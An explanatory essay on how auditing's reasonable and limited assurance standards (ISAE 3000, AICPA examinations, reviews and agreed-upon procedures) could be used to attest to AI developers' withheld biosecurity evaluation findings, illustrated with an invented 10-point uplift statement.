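# Reasonable and limited assurance in auditing as a model for attesting to withheld AI biosecurity findings

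## What auditors mean by assurance, and why AI biosecurity findings are withheld

In auditing, assurance is the extra confidence people can place in a statement because someone independent has examined the evidence behind it and reported the result. In a company audit, for example, the directors draw up the accounts, an outside accountant tests them, and investors who will never see the ledgers rely on the accountant's opinion. Accountants also provide assurance on statements outside finance, such as those about sustainability or compliance with a law. They work at two levels: reasonable assurance, which ends in a positive opinion, and limited assurance, which takes less work and ends in a statement that nothing wrong came to the accountant's attention.

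The investor's difficulty is greater for readers of statements about AI and biological weapons. Several companies that build advanced AI models test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon, and they publish their conclusions. They withhold much of the evidence because the test tasks and the model's best answers could help an attacker. Outside readers must therefore trust the company or a third party that has seen the evidence. That third party could use audit standards, which have a developed set of rules on what work to do and how to word the result.

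### What developers publish and what they keep back

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons. It crosses the higher threshold if it can substitute for the few leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold.

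The document's wording on the lower threshold varies. The executive summary states without qualification that the model has the capability. In the detailed section, Anthropic writes that full confidence is difficult and that, out of caution, it has treated earlier, less capable models as having the capability. These statements need different evidence, so a verifier would have to settle which one it was checking.

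Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Part of the evidence was a trial of uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases a person's success at a task. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25%, the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and the group using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11. Anthropic reported the Claude groups' results as ratios to the internet-only score, 2.53 and 1.70, against a threshold of 2.8 for its stronger safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human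 uplift trials* (2025). By February 2026, Anthropic had not repeated the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

Readers can do little with such figures without the rubric. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined the Opus 4 version of the trial and found that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. One of the trial's thresholds was five times the internet baseline, which would mean a score of 125%, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether scores can go above 100%.

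Material from AI biosecurity tests is withheld mainly because it could be misused. A list of test tasks shows which steps of the work matter, and a transcript in which the model helped gives that help to anyone who reads it. Even a table of results broken down by step could direct an attacker to the stages where the model is most useful. Publishing the questions can also make the test unreliable for later models, because the questions can end up in their training data.

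Commercial secrecy is another reason for withholding findings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is about models acting against their developer's wishes, not biology, but its introduction gives both reasons for removing text: some passages would increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave its technical staff access to the full text and promised access to some external reviewers.

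Epoch AI doubted that hazard explains every omission from system cards. The cards often leave out details that are hardly dangerous, such as the range of a score or who carried out the adversarial testing. A verifier therefore has reason to ask on what ground the developer withheld each detail.

Epoch AI also pointed out that a developer that finds a dangerous capability faces extra safety work and delay, which gives it some reason to test lightly or report less than it found. Lapses can also happen without that motive. Anthropic disclosed one in August 2026, which The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a published letter to Anthropic about a separate matter, incidents in which models took real-world actions during tests, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate"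 the company's claim about its safeguards while it withholds the logs.

Some outsiders can read withheld text. The evaluation group METR read five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

In a hypothetical case, a developer states that its model raised novices' success rate on a set of biology laboratory tasks by no more than 10 percentage points compared with internet search, but withholds the tasks and the results. Legislators want to know whether they can believe the figure, and an independent body agrees to examine the evidence and report on it.

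The rules for such work come mainly from ISAE 3000 (Revised), a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In the United States, the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) serve a similar purpose. Sustainability reports are moving to a separate standard, but according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISAE 3000 remains in use for other assurance work outside historical financial information. Work on an AI biosecurity finding falls into that category. IAASB (2026) amended ISAE 3000 in line with new ethical requirements on using outside experts, which matter to any accountant who would need biologists to read the evidence.

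The definitions below follow the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), the Malaysian edition of ISAE 3000.

| Part | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The party answerable for the thing examined | The developer |
| Measurer or evaluator | The party that applies the criteria and produces the result | The developer's testing team |
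| Verifier ("practitioner" in the standard) | The independent party that gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | The body that sees the tasks and results |
| Engaging party | The party that agrees the terms with the verifier | The developer, or a legislature |
| Intended users | The people expected to rely on the report | Legislators, regulators, the public |
| Underlying subject matter | The thing measured | The model's effect on novices' success |
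| Criteria | The benchmarks for measuring it | The task set, the scoring rules, the definition of a novice, the comparison with internet search |
| Subject matter information | The result of the measurement, here the statement examined | "No more than 10 percentage points" |

Every engagement needs at least a responsible party, a verifier and intended users. One party can hold several roles other than verifier. For example, a developer that commissions a check of its own test results is the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. It can also be an intended user, but not the only one. The verifier cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. A regulator that inspects the evidence to make its own decision is therefore a user with unusual access, and its inspection gives nobody else assurance in the auditors' sense.

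Naming "the public" as a user creates a practical problem because a verifier cannot know what every possible reader wants from the report. When a report may reach many people with a broad range of interests, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition allows the verifier to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests.

Criteria need the closest attention because the same facts can yield different results under different benchmarks. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. In the invented case, the developer counts percentage points, whereas Anthropic used ratios. If 25% of novices succeed with internet search alone, a 10-point rise takes them to 35%, a ratio of 1.4. If only 5% succeed alone, the same rise takes them to 15%, a ratio of 3, which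 is above Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. The developer's sentence is true in both situations, and readers can't tell which one applies because the developer withholds the results.

Criteria can also change while a model stays the same. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model might reach the older threshold but not the newer one, so a report that a model is "below the threshold" means little unless it identifies which version of the threshold was used.

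Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is a difference between the statement and what properly applying the criteria would have shown, including any omissions. Suppose the developer tested a model that refused many of the novices' questions, but did not report the refusals. The 10-point figure could be arithmetically correct and still mislead anyone worried about an attacker who gets round the refusals. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in several of its biology tests, and it took some results from an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed.

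### Checking a statement or measuring the thing oneself

In an attestation engagement, the verifier checks a measurement made by someone else. In the invented developer's case, the verifier would read the withheld tasks, inspect the participants' records, re-mark some of their work and recalculate the difference between the groups. In a direct engagement, the verifier does the measuring itself, so it would recruit its own novices, run its own trial and publish its own figure.

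Whether an engagement is an attestation engagement or a direct one depends on who did the measuring. If the verifier ran the trial, the developer cannot turn the work into an attestation engagement by later signing a statement that adopts the result. ISAE 3000 sets requirements for attestation engagements, and practitioners may adapt them for direct ones.

Existing AI evaluations are often closer to direct measurement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own tests of OpenAI's model rather than checking a figure OpenAI had produced. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Deloitte's part in the Anthropic trial is a less obvious case. Although Deloitte was an outside firm, it produced the measurement itself by marking the plans. If it had then given an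 opinion on the scores, it would have been reviewing its own work.

A verifier that checks a developer's trial inherits any weaknesses in the trial's design, including in the choice of tasks. A verifier that runs its own trial avoids this problem, but it needs access to the model and people qualified to handle hazardous material, and nobody independent checks its measurement.

### The two levels, and what they measure

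In a reasonable assurance engagement, the verifier does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the developer's statement is fairly stated." In limited assurance, the verifier does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's statement is materially misstated." A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change users' decisions.

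Neither reasonable nor limited assurance provides certainty. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives the review of a listed company's half-year accounts as the everyday example of limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions management and compares the figures with what was expected. Such limited checks can be enough because the same auditor already knows the company from its annual audit. A verifier examining a developer's biology trial for the first time has no such background knowledge.

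The level of assurance reflects how much work supports a conclusion, not how dangerous the model is. Suppose a second developer states that its model raised novices' success by 40 points, and a verifier does the full work and gives a clean opinion at the reasonable level. The first developer's 10-point statement gets a clean conclusion at the limited level. The second developer's statement has stronger assurance, but on these figures its model is more worrying. A reader who took "reasonable assurance" to mean "reasonably safe" would wrongly conclude that the second model is the safer one.

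A clean conclusion also covers only what the statement claims. The invented statement compares AI with internet search for novices on one set of tasks, not for experts or on other tasks. Such a result can be weak evidence of real danger. Anthropic gave several reasons why it is hard to tell from its own test scores how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work. One is that it has to test models on proxies, which are tasks that call for similar skills, instead of the dangerous tasks themselves.

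### Where negative assurance came from

Limited assurance was formerly called negative assurance, and auditors were long uneasy about it. Part of the background is a 1940s dispute among American accountants over what to write when they had done some work on a company's accounts but not enough for an opinion. The rule at the time required them to withhold the opinion, state their findings and, "if appropriate", give their reasons. A reader could see the accountant's name beside the figures and a list of what the accountant had and had not done, but no indication of how much assurance that work provided.

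In June 1949 the executive director of the American Institute of Accountants sent members a proposed replacement. It would require accountants in this position to state that they could not express an opinion on the accounts as a whole and explain why, instead of only listing the procedures they had omitted (Carey, 1949). Weighing the omissions was "incumbent upon the accountant, not upon the reader". An earlier version had met resistance, partly from practitioners who thought it would require a lengthy explanation even when they had only typed up a client's figures. The revised text allowed a short printed warning in that case.

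The proposal dealt with missing opinions and did not name negative assurance, but the objection applies to both. An accountant can truthfully say "nothing came to our attention" after a thorough search or after barely looking. When the phrase accompanies a refusal to give an opinion, it also restores some of the reassurance that the refusal removed.

Negative assurance survived where the recipient could judge the work behind it. Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new securities to investors, ask its auditor for a "comfort letter" that covers, among other things, unaudited figures from after the last annual accounts. The auditor gives negative assurance on those figures, and the underwriter has usually discussed in advance which checks the auditor will make. GAO's *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1970), a training text from the US government's audit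 office, has a separate entry for comfort letters, which suggests they were an established subject by then.

ISAE 3000 extends the negative form to readers who took no part in such discussions. Because these readers lack the underwriter's knowledge, the standard gives them two protections. The verifier must plan to obtain a "meaningful" level of assurance, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The report must also summarise the work done, so that readers can judge how much to rely on the conclusion. The summary is the harder requirement to meet for a finding about AI and biological risk, because fully describing which tasks the verifier examined and how may disclose some of what the developer withheld.

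## How the standards separate reasonable from limited assurance

ISAE 3000 applies most of its rules equally to both levels of assurance. Of its 83 numbered paragraphs, only four (46 to 49) come in two versions, marked L for limited and R for reasonable. They govern how the verifier looks for errors and what it must do when it sees signs of one. A few other paragraphs set different report wording for each level. Guidance paragraphs, whose numbers begin with A, follow the requirements. In the 2022 text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the later guidance numbers are one higher than in the IAASB's 2013 original, so A175 in the original is A176 in the 2022 text.

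### The definitions in paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 separates the two levels by engagement risk, which is the risk that the verifier gives a wrong conclusion when the statement is materially misstated. The verifier accepts more of that risk for limited assurance. Neither definition contains a number, and according to the guidance, a verifier cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance it plans to reach (A4).

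Engagement risk is the risk that a verifier gives a clean conclusion on a wrong statement. It does not include the risk of rejecting a correct one, as a verifier would if it wrongly rejected the developer's 10-point figure. This definition suits a finding about biological risk, where false reassurance is the more dangerous error.

Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because verifiers test samples, use judgement, and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive (A14). In the invented case, the verifier arrived after the novices had finished their tasks, so it can re-mark their work but cannot watch them do it.

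### How the verifier looks for errors

Suppose the developer's trial had 50 novices in each group. Ten succeeded with internet search alone (20%) and 15 with the model (30%). The difference is the 10 percentage points in the developer's statement.

For limited assurance, the verifier must learn enough about the trial to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely, and then design procedures for those areas (46L and 48L). For reasonable assurance, it must identify and assess the risks of material misstatement and respond to them (46R and 48R). A verifier giving limited assurance could therefore look at little besides the marking if it decided that errors were most likely there, because the graders had to use judgement. A verifier giving reasonable assurance would also have to consider whether the developer left out novices who gave up, whether anyone in the internet group used another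 AI model, and whether the developer tested the same version that it released.

A verifier has less room to focus on selected parts when the statement is short. Under the guidance, the verifier may focus on certain parts of a sustainability report, for example, but may work on all of a statement that covers only a single area (A105). The developer's statement is one number, so it resembles the second case. A verifier that finds no areas where problems are likely must still do enough work to reach a meaningful level of assurance (A112).

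Paragraph 47 deals with how the developer arrived at its figure. For limited assurance, the verifier must consider the process, and may do so by asking the testing team about it (A107). For reasonable assurance, it must understand the relevant internal controls, which are the checks an organisation builds into its own work to prevent or catch errors. In a biology trial, these might include hiding from the graders which group an answer came from, setting exclusion criteria for participants in advance, and keeping logs that nobody can edit. The verifier must evaluate the design of these controls and establish that the developer put them into practice, which requires more than asking staff. For example, it could inspect the original marking sheets for labels that revealed the group.

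Paragraph 48R also requires a verifier giving reasonable assurance to test whether the controls worked throughout the trial if the verifier's risk assessment assumes that they did, or if other procedures cannot provide enough evidence on their own. A trial with human participants probably meets the second condition. The verifier cannot rerun it under the same conditions, so most of the evidence consists of the developer's records, which are weak evidence if someone could have altered or dropped entries. Paragraph 48L, which covers limited assurance, has no such requirement.

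Both levels of assurance draw on the same seven kinds of procedure (A109). The verifier can inspect records, observe work, confirm facts with outsiders, recalculate figures, repeat a step of the work, ask questions, or use analytical procedures, which compare a figure with the value expected from other information. For limited assurance, the verifier may rely more on questions and analytical procedures, examine fewer items, and use less detailed data (A3).

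Analytical procedures can also be much less precise for limited assurance. The verifier's expectation may predict only the direction of a trend or relationship, whereas reasonable assurance requires an expectation precise enough to reveal a material misstatement. For example, a verifier might expect novices to do better with the model than without it, and would find that expectation met whether the true difference was 10 or 20 points.

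Relying heavily on questions also tends to produce less reliable evidence. According to the guidance, evidence the verifier obtains directly is generally more reliable than answers to its questions, and records made at the time are generally more reliable than later recollections (A149).

### The duty to investigate further

Although limited assurance involves less work, a verifier must carry out additional procedures if it becomes aware of something that makes it believe the statement may be materially misstated (paragraph 49L). It continues until it can either conclude that the matter is unlikely to cause a material misstatement or determine that it does cause one. If it can do neither, it lacks the evidence needed for a conclusion, which is called a scope limitation (A117).

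Suppose the verifier re-marks 10 of the 50 attempts by novices who used the model. The developer marked one of them as a failure, but the verifier's biologist considers it a success. If the biologist is right, the model group has 16 successes instead of 15, or 32%, and the difference rises from 10 percentage points to 12. That one error would make the developer's statement false, so the verifier has to resolve the disagreement and probably re-mark more attempts.

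The same disagreement would matter less if only 11 novices had succeeded with the model, because the difference would then be 2 points and it would take five such errors to raise it above 10. The guidance gives similar examples. If the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, more work may be necessary because the result is so close to the limit (A115). If an error would have to reach 10,000 units to be material and the verifier suspects an error of 100 units, the verifier can generally stop (A114).

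The duty to investigate narrows the gap between limited and reasonable assurance, since a verifier that finds a problem may do almost as much work on it as reasonable assurance would require. But the duty starts only when the verifier becomes aware of a problem. If it had re-marked none of the attempts, it would not have found the disputed one and could have given a clean conclusion.

For reasonable assurance, the verifier has already assessed the risks, so paragraph 49R instead requires the verifier to revise that assessment if new evidence conflicts with it, and to change the planned procedures to match.

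If evidence is missing, for example because the developer refuses to hand over the participants' logs, the parties may not change the engagement from reasonable to limited assurance for that reason (A59). They may change it if, for example, the intended users' needs have changed, but the verifier must still take account of the evidence it has already obtained (29).

### How much work "meaningful" assurance requires

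Limited assurance has to be meaningful, but it can range widely, from just above the "clearly more than inconsequential" minimum to just below reasonable assurance (A5). The verifier decides where in that range an engagement should fall.

Two verifiers could therefore reach the same conclusion about the 10-point figure after very different amounts of work. One might interview the testing team, read the trial plan and recalculate the difference from a table of results. The other might re-mark 40 of the 100 attempts, trace every excluded participant and compare the logs with the reported scores. If neither finds a problem, both can write that nothing has come to their attention. Readers can tell the two engagements apart only from the required summary of the work (A6).

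The guidance lists factors that help a verifier decide what is meaningful (A7). One is accepted practice for similar statements, but assurance on AI biology trials has no settled practice. Another is what the engaging party asks for. A developer may specify certain procedures, but the verifier may decide that others are also needed.

The most important factor for a biosecurity finding is what could happen if the conclusion is wrong. The greater the consequences for users, the higher the level of assurance must be to be meaningful, and the guidance accepts that sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. A legislator who wrongly believed the 10-point figure might vote against safeguards that the model needed. On this reasoning, limited assurance may be too weak for some statements about AI and biological weapons, however clearly the verifier describes its work.

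Another factor on the same list, users' expectation of a quick and inexpensive conclusion, favors limited assurance instead. Legislators may well want an answer before a model's release. The guidance does not rank the factors. For a biological risk, the consequences of an error should usually outweigh speed, because the harm would reach people who had no part in setting the deadline.

A verifier can give separate conclusions on different aspects of a statement, at different levels of assurance (A2). For example, it might give reasonable assurance that the developer calculated the difference correctly from the recorded scores, and limited assurance that the graders marked the attempts consistently. That would be more informative than a single limited conclusion, provided readers did not think the reasonable assurance also covered the marking.

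### What stays the same at both levels

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance (A10), so choosing limited assurance does not lower the standard for the statement itself. For example, a developer might state that its model gives novices "little practical help" without defining help or explaining how the developer measured it. A verifier could not provide either level of assurance on that statement, because two competent verifiers could apply the words differently and reach opposite conclusions.

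The same rule applies to the underlying subject matter, which is what the developer measured (A41). People must be able to identify and measure it consistently. If a model's effect on novices is too unstable to measure against the chosen criteria, a verifier cannot solve the problem by doing less work. Before accepting the engagement, the verifier must decide whether a withheld finding passes these tests.

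Materiality is the same at both levels of assurance because it depends on what users need to know (A92). If an error of 3 percentage points could reasonably change legislators' decisions, it is material under either one. With limited assurance, the verifier accepts a greater chance of missing an error of that size, but does not tolerate larger errors.

Many duties apply in full at both levels. The verifier must work with professional scepticism (37) and consider evidence against the statement as well as evidence for it (64). It must ask the developer to confirm in writing that the developer has provided all the relevant information it knows of (56). It must keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand what it did and why (79). These records are especially important for a withheld finding, because a later inspector may be the only other person who sees how the verifier reached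 its conclusion.

### Examinations and reviews under the American standards

The AICPA calls a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving any assurance.

The current structure dates from Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) No. 18, which took effect for reports dated on or after 1 May 2017. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, SSAE 18 based its sections on common concepts (AT-C 105), examinations (AT-C 205) and reviews (AT-C 210) on ISAE 3000. A practitioner follows AT-C 105 and the section for the service being performed, and sometimes a third section for the subject. SSAE 18 had subject sections for forecasts and other prospective financial information, pro forma financial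 information, compliance, and controls at companies that process financial data for others.

SSAE 21, one of two later statements that changed the services, added a direct examination, AT-C 206, in which the accountant measures the subject. Previously, a company had to measure the subject itself before it could obtain an examination report. EY's *AICPA issues new guidance that is intended to expand the use of* (2020) explains that some small and young companies lacked the staff or systems to do so. In a direct examination, the accountant's opinion conveys the result of the measurement. The company need not make any statement about that result, but it remains responsible for the subject and for the suitability of the criteria.

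According to the Journal of Accountancy, the main change SSAE 22 made to reviews was to make limited assurance their goal, so a review is no longer just asking questions and performing analytical procedures. The practitioner's report must also summarise the work done, and the practitioner can give an adverse conclusion when the subject matter is materially and pervasively misstated.

American reviews are worded slightly differently from international ones. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) quotes the objective, which is to report whether the practitioner is "aware of any material modifications that should be made". In a clean review of the invented statement, the verifier would therefore report not being aware of any material modifications that should be made to it.

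Older American texts call the level of assurance a review provides "moderate assurance". The term appears in attestation standards kept by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* describes an examination report as giving a "high degree of assurance". In an older report, "moderate assurance" is equivalent to limited assurance, not a level between limited and reasonable.

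### What American practitioners cannot review

ISAE 3000 allows a direct engagement at either level (2), but the AICPA's standards appear to allow one only at the reasonable level. AT-C 206 covers direct examinations, but no section covers direct reviews. The Journal of Accountancy reported that a 2018 proposal would have renamed the review and stopped requiring practitioners to request a written statement from the responsible party when they report directly on the subject matter. The review kept its name, and the responsible party still has to make a statement.

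Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) illustrates the effect with an invented day care centre. The centre advertises that its policies exceed legal requirements, for example by providing three carers for every eight young children where the regulations require two for every ten. Customers and regulators ask for a report on the advertising. The centre lacks a reasonable basis for its own statement, which it would need for either a review or an examination of that statement. A direct examination does not require a statement, but practitioners cannot use it for compliance with regulations. The centre therefore settles for agreed-upon procedures.

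A developer that had never run a proper trial similarly could not obtain a review of its 10-point figure, because the verifier's work cannot substitute for the developer's own basis for the statement. It could ask a verifier to run the trial as a direct examination, but the verifier would then have to obtain reasonable assurance. Under these rules, an outside evaluator that runs its own biology tests cannot choose limited assurance just because it has little time before a model's release.

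Reviews are also not allowed for some subjects. An older PCAOB rule barred practitioners from accepting a review of an organisation's compliance with specified requirements, or of the effectiveness of its internal control over compliance. For forecasts that third parties might use, PCAOB's *AT Section 301* refers to examinations, agreed-upon procedures and compilations (in which an accountant helps to assemble the figures without giving assurance), but not to reviews.

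AT-C 210 probably keeps these restrictions. The Journal of Accountancy's 2022 article advises practitioners to check whether the standards prohibit a review because of the subject matter, but it does not list the prohibited subjects. The article also treats a review as one of the day care centre's options. That is consistent with a ban on reviewing compliance only if reviewing whether written policies match the regulations is different from reviewing whether staff obeyed them. A verifier should check the current text of AT-C 210 before offering a review in this area.

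The restrictions would matter for AI safeguards. The older rules would not prevent a review of the developer's 10-point figure, because it is a past measurement. But if the developer states that its filters blocked dangerous biology requests effectively for six months, as a law required, it is making a statement about an internal control over compliance. If the restriction applies, a verifier working under AICPA rules could offer an examination or agreed-upon procedures, but not a review. It is less clear whether the restriction would cover filters that the developer uses only because of its own safety policy.

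One practical argument for the restriction is that reviews rely mostly on questions and analytical procedures, which are poor at showing whether a control worked every day. For example, Anthropic's filters were off for 133 million contractor chats. If staff do not know about such a gap, they cannot report it when asked, and overall totals may look normal. To find it, a verifier would have to test whether the filters were running on each system over the whole period, which is done in an examination rather than a review.

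ISAE 3000 has no such restriction. Its guidance includes sample wording for limited assurance on compliance with a law (A181) and gives the effectiveness of internal control as an example of something a statement might cover (A19). A verifier using ISAE 3000 could therefore accept a request for limited assurance on a developer's filters that a verifier using AICPA standards might have to refuse. A reader of a limited assurance report on AI safeguards needs to know which standards the verifier followed.

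### Agreed-upon procedures

Agreed-upon procedures suit factual checks. The parties agree on what the practitioner will do, and the practitioner reports what it found. In the invented case, the verifier might count the participants' records, compare them with the enrolment list and recalculate the difference between the groups. It could then report 50 records for each group and a difference of 10 percentage points, but it would not conclude whether the developer's statement is fairly stated.

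Agreed-upon procedures leave out judgement, as EY illustrates with royalty audits. A drug company may license a product for a percentage of sales, with a higher rate for sales to the licensee's related parties on terms that independent companies would not have agreed. The accountant can add up the sales but would probably not assess whether the terms were fair, because the standard does not permit that judgement. The difficult questions in a biology trial also require judgement. The verifier could report how many novices the graders passed, but not whether the tasks were a sensible test of useful laboratory skill.

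The service also shifts responsibility to the people who choose the checks. Under PCAOB's older *AT Section 201*, the specified users took responsibility for whether the procedures were sufficient, and only they could use the report. The practitioner gave neither an opinion nor negative assurance. Under the current AT-C 215, a practitioner can issue a report for general use, and the users need not have agreed to the procedures, but the engaging party must acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose.

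This flexibility is risky when the evidence is secret. A developer could choose a few checks that its trial would easily pass, acknowledge that they are appropriate, and publish the findings under an accounting firm's name. Every finding might be accurate even though nobody acting for the public had considered whether the checks addressed the doubtful parts of the trial. Agreed-upon procedures would be more useful if legislators or their scientific advisers helped choose the checks.

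### The revisions proposed in 2026

In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revising AT-C 105, 205 and 210, with comments due by 30 June. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes the proposals, which would add no requirements to the sections on direct examinations and agreed-upon procedures.

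One proposed change would replace the phrase "review evidence" with "evidence". The board wanted to make clear that a review requires less evidence than an examination, not a different kind. The practitioner would also do significantly less to evaluate the evidence in a review. In an examination, the practitioner would have to obtain evidence that the information used is accurate and complete, and decide whether it is precise and detailed enough. The proposed review section does not require either.

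The missing test of completeness is a serious weakness when a finding is withheld. Suppose the developer gives the verifier a file with 50 records for the model group, but the group began with 58 novices, and most of the missing eight succeeded. Every record in the file could be genuine and correctly marked, and the 10-point difference would still be wrong. Public readers could not discover the omission because they never see the file. A verifier doing a review should compare the file with the enrolment list, but the proposed rules would not specifically require it to obtain evidence of completeness.

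The proposals keep the American version of the distinction between identifying likely problem areas in a review and assessing risks in an examination. Practitioners call the review approach "risk awareness". Examinations would have more demanding rules on assessing risks, including the risk of fraud, and practitioners would have to assess those risks at a level of detail that suits the subject.

Reviews would still focus on asking questions and on analytical procedures, but the proposed text reaffirms that asking questions alone is not enough for limited assurance. Analytical procedures may be impracticable if the subject is not financial or numerical, in which case the practitioner must use other procedures. For example, a developer might state in writing its judgement that its model's answers contain no important new help for novices. A verifier reviewing that judgement would have no total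 to compare with an expected figure, and would need another procedure, such as having biologists read a sample of the answers.

The proposals would also allow a practitioner to give a qualified conclusion in a review when it cannot obtain all the evidence it needs. If the possible effects of the missing evidence are both material and pervasive, the practitioner should withdraw where practicable and otherwise issue a disclaimer.

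### The three American services compared

The sample wording below applies each service to the developer's 10-point statement.

| Service | Work | Wording | Assurance given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination (AT-C 205; AT-C 206 if the verifier does the measuring) | The verifier assesses the risks of material misstatement and gathers enough evidence to respond to them, testing controls where necessary | "In our opinion, the developer's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects." Under AT-C 206, the opinion gives the verifier's own result | Reasonable |
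| Review (AT-C 210) | The verifier identifies likely problem areas and relies mainly on questions and analytical procedures, with other procedures where these do not suit the subject | "We are not aware of any material modifications that should be made to the developer's statement for it to be fairly stated." | Limited |
| Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | The verifier carries out specified checks, which the engaging party acknowledges as appropriate | "We recalculated the difference between the two groups and found it to be 10 percentage points." | None |

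## Deciding whether a withheld finding can be assured at all

Before choosing between reasonable and limited assurance, a verifier must establish that it can give assurance at all. Paragraph 24 of IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires suitable roles for the parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria that the intended users can see, access to evidence, a written report and a rational purpose. The verifier decides whether these preconditions are met from preliminary knowledge and conversations with the developer, perhaps before reading any of the withheld tasks.

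If a precondition is missing and the parties cannot fix this, the verifier must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to (25). If the verifier accepts the work for that reason, it may not state in its report that the work followed ISAE 3000.

### Subject matter and selective framing

The developer's 10-point figure probably has an appropriate subject matter, because the trial is over and produced numbers that someone else can check. A statement that nobody will use the model to make a weapon next year would be much harder to assure, because it concerns the future, where we can expect less objective evidence (A53), and depends on people the verifier cannot observe.

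A true statement about one part of a subject can hide a worse result elsewhere. In an IAASB example, a company asks for a report on its environmentally beneficial programmes, and the verifier may need to consider whether the company is leaving out more significant programmes with less favourable outcomes (A44). Suppose the developer also ran its trial with biology graduates, whose success rose by 35 points. The statement about novices would still be accurate, but legislators who read it as an assessment of the whole model would be misled.

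Outsiders may not know that the second trial exists, so the verifier has to ask which other groups, tasks and model versions the developer tested. It should also ask how the developer plans to present the result. If the developer will not mention the graduates, the verifier has good reason to refuse to issue a report on the novices alone.

Narrowing a statement can also be legitimate. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the verifier may report on that aspect, and may need to say that the report does not cover the rest (A36). For example, a developer might want assurance that its model gives "no help with biological weapons" when the only sound measurements concern novices doing laboratory tasks. The verifier could accept a statement about novices doing those tasks if the developer left out the rest because nobody could measure it, but should object if the reason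 was bad results.

### The five marks of suitable criteria

Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable (A45).

Relevant criteria produce a result that helps users make decisions. In the invented case, the tasks must resemble the work that would hold back a real attacker. Epoch AI criticised ProtocolQA, a public test that asks a model to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The tasks must also be suitably difficult. If most novices pass without help, or nobody passes with it, the trial will show a small difference however useful the model is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

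Criteria are complete if a finding reported under them leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. Criteria can include disclosure rules, so the developer's criteria should require it to report the success rate with internet search alone, how many people dropped out and whether the model refused questions.

Reliability means that different verifiers using the criteria in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Small expert panels make this hard to show. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's decision on novel weapons depended mostly on exercises with human experts. These may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A different three might have disagreed with them. In the invented case, the verifier could test reliability by having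 two biologists mark the same attempts separately.

Neutral criteria give a result free from bias. The developer could report the same result as a rise of 10 percentage points or as a ratio of 1.5, and the model would pass a limit of 10 points but fail a ratio limit of 1.4. A developer that chose its measure after seeing the results could pick the one it passed, so the verifier should ask for a trial plan dated before the trial began.

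Understandable criteria give a result that the intended users can follow. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one set of virology tasks, against a threshold of 0.8 for its stronger safeguards. Readers can see that the model exceeded the threshold, but they cannot tell from the two numbers what a model scoring 0.8 can do.

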